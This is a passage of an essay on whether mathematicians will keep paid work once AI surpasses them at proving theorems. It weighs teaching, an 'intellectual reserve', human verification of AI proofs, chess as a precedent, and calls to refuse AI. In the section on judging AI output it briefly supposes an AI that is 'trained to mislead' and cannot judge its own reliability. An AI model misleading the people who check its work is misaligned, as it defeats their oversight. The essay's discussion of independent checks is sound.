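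Mark Braverman, a Princeton computer scientist, thinks it is up to mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. He compares proofs that are easy to produce to gold after the invention of alchemy, when nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering its price. He sees people as the reference point for what matters in mathematics, rather than as competing with machines. He adds that a community can only be that reference point if many of its members still do mathematics themselves.

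He also thinks outsiders rarely complain seriously about the cost of mathematicians. But the headline of Pinsker (2026), in *Rage Against the Machine*, includes the complaint that mathematicians oppose AI "While Taxpayers Foot the Bill!" At an assumed $200,000 each in pay and benefits, 8,000 mathematicians would cost $1.6 billion a year, or less than $5 per American. Even that low a cost doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay it, and the people who want mathematics understood are mostly mathematicians.

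Hadari and Koberda suggest that mathematicians could also study AI's mathematics somewhat as physicists study nature, with both theory and experiment. They recognise that AI could do this work too, and describe human participation in mathematics as "historically contingent".

### The intellectual reserve

Etingof and Gerovitch base their case for mathematicians on four functions of mathematics: discovering fundamental truths, being part of human culture, providing tools for applications and developing people's ability to think. They expect all four to remain important, and they accept that AI may eventually choose questions better than people do. The functions differ greatly in who would pay for them.

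If AI were better at finding mathematical truths, that function would support few human posts, apart from the work of understanding them. Buyers care least about who did the mathematics when they want it for applications, so a company would have little reason to prefer a person. Etingof and Gerovitch hope for jobs in AI safety, where a company or government might want a person to check an AI. As culture, mathematics would compete for money with poetry and ancient history. It has endowments that donors have already restricted to it, but these support existing chairs and don't grow with the number of young people who want one.

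Teaching pays for far more jobs than the other three functions, and probably would even if AI did everything better, at least for a while. Etingof and Gerovitch expect universities to change slowly. Of the 19,900 people with doctorates in mathematics or statistics who worked at American four-year colleges in 2023, about 12,350 listed research as their first or second activity. If universities paid only for teaching, the other 7,550 could carry on much as before, and many of the 12,350 might keep their jobs but lose their research time.

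Etingof and Gerovitch therefore add an argument for research itself. Nobody can predict which expertise society will need, and developing it takes years of training. A strong mathematical community is an "intellectual reserve", which they compare to a fire department. Its members have to keep doing research even when there is no emergency, because expertise at the frontier lasts only as long as people keep exercising it. Kontorovich also likes the idea, although his own argument doesn't depend on it.

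The comparison with firefighters also suggests how large a reserve of mathematicians might be. A town hires only enough firefighters to reach any fire in time. If the country wanted 50 experts in each of about 30 subfields of mathematics, it would need 1,500, less than a quarter of the 6,450 people whose main activity in 2023 was university research in mathematics or statistics. A more cautious government might want 200 in each, or 6,000, which is close to the present number. Etingof and Gerovitch don't propose a size, though the strength of their argument depends on it.

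Mathematicians could be paid to serve as a reserve, much like a fire department, but a fire department is valuable partly because nobody else puts out fires. If AI could do all mathematics better, mathematicians would be needed only in emergencies when people couldn't get AI or couldn't trust it. They could train for these by proving theorems that AI had already proved, as firefighters train on fires they light themselves. The reserve is therefore a good reason to pay people to stay expert, but not necessarily to pay them to find new results.

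### Judging what AI produces

Koberda bases his Epistemic Axiom on distrust of AI. In his essay on training, he defines the intellectual agency he wants to preserve as judgement exercised from within mathematics, including choosing questions, directing a line of research and recognising when one needs outside expertise. He distinguishes this agency from a manager's ability to give orders to people or machines, and thinks people could keep it even if AI systems had it too.

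A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof shows what the judging might involve. In October the mathematicians Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen reported discrepancies between OpenAI's published prose argument and the Lean version. Klainerman cites their work as a reason to examine what a formal proof establishes. Lean has checked the formal argument, so the theorem is not in doubt. But an engineer who used a step from the prose version would be relying on something Lean had not checked, and might want an expert to compare the two versions.

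Under the Solved Axiom, an AI could make this comparison better than any expert. The remaining reason to employ a person is independence, because an AI that has made a mistake or been trained to mislead is a poor judge of its own reliability. A rival company's model would be cheaper than a person but less independent. Governments and buyers who wanted more assurance could require a human to sign off, but that might employ only a few hundred experts.

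Braverman wants mathematically trained people throughout industry, government and daily life, as a "defense in depth" against a society that simply defers to its machines. Few of them would be research mathematicians. They would affect the profession mainly by needing teachers, which is another reason for university posts that are mostly teaching.

### What happened to chess players

Computers have already overtaken people at chess, as mathematicians fear they will at proving theorems. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person and a computer working together, known as a centaur, could beat a computer alone. In a 2005 tournament open to such teams, two amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters.

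Kontorovich recalls that chess computers soon became so strong that a centaur, a team of human and computer, tended to lose whenever the human departed from the computer's preferred move. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was also the work of a centaur, and chess suggests that such partnerships may be temporary. They could last longer in mathematics, because chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas people still decide what counts as success in mathematics. But that advantage also disappears if one grants the Solved Axiom in full.

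Professional chess has survived even though computers play better than people. The two players in the 2024 world championship competed for $2.5 million, though a free phone program could have beaten either of them. Spectators want to see what people can do, and many more people play and take lessons. This supports Kontorovich's belief that people will keep learning difficult things from each other after machines surpass them.

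Chess is a less encouraging example for salaries. About 2,000 people are grandmasters, and probably only the best few dozen can live well on prizes and appearance fees. Many of the rest teach, write or make videos, and universities don't have chess departments to employ them. If mathematics supported people in the same way, it would have a few famous performers, more private teachers and a great many amateurs like van Doorn.

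Chess players have always been paid to perform. Nobody bought their moves to use them, so computers didn't replace anything they sold. Mathematicians are paid partly for their results, and they would lose that part of their income. They also have a smaller audience, because a beginner can follow a chess game with a commentator's help, but hardly anyone can follow the proof of a new theorem. Hundreds of people came to hear Thorne in Cambridge, but they were mathematicians, who depend on others for their own salaries.

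### Refusing AI

Chess remained a human contest because tournaments forbid players to consult a computer, and some mathematicians want similar limits in research. In *Slow Maths*, Isabelle Gallagher (2026), who heads the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping that mathematicians can obtain themselves or sometimes get without limit from their institutions. She blames her own profession as well as AI companies. She says mathematicians were already making heroes of colleagues for technical prowess and publication counts, and racing frantically to publish without asking what it was for.

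Scholze has made a personal choice not to use AI when thinking about his ideas, and he generally avoids reading text it has written. He compares ideas to children, who need nurturing over years, and says he wouldn't want AI to educate his children either. Avoiding AI is easier for someone in his position than for a postdoc who needs another paper before applying for jobs.

The mathematician Weinreich calls for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", as quoted in Windows on Theory. Under his proposal, departments would ban AI from student work and reserve some posts for mathematicians who avoid it. Reserved posts would protect those who follow Scholze's example but lack his reputation. But unless donors paid for extra posts, reserving them would only change who gets the existing jobs.

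Departments would also have to enforce the rule against AI help. Chess officials can watch a player for five hours and search the room, but nobody can watch a mathematician for the three years she might spend on a theorem. An oral examination would show whether she understands her theorem, but not whether AI found it. Etingof and Gerovitch respect people who choose not to use AI, but they think committees should judge the mathematician and value a theorem equally however she reached it. Their rule is more practical because a committee can apply it without finding out whether she used AI.

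The Association for Human Mathematics protested against the October manuscripts, partly on the grounds that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, imagines the English mathematician G. H. Hardy saying this to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian genius who sent him pages of new formulas. The comparison is a good reply, because mathematicians have never needed permission to prove something. But Ramanujan's letters did not flood a field with results or threaten anyone's job. Aaronson wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better and to slow down. He also gives a practical reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, which is that people who understood the ideas in the 372 papers could use them to do new things.

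Klainerman calls the October release hostile, but he would still allow AI, provided that researchers direct it, set the goals and take responsibility for the results. He proposes that the National Science Foundation, American universities and private foundations set up a consortium to give researchers powerful AI, with enforceable guarantees that nobody will train models on their unpublished ideas. Those guarantees would address the fear that sharing an idea means losing it, which young mathematicians also expressed in the survey.

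None of these limits would bind OpenAI or Anthropic, which can prove theorems without a department's approval. Outside use of AI hardly matters in chess, because a computer's win elsewhere doesn't spoil a tournament. It would matter less in mathematics too if departments gave credit for understanding a theorem and not only for proving it first. It is harder to predict whether taxpayers and students would then pay for slower work by people, since chess players never had to ask them for money.
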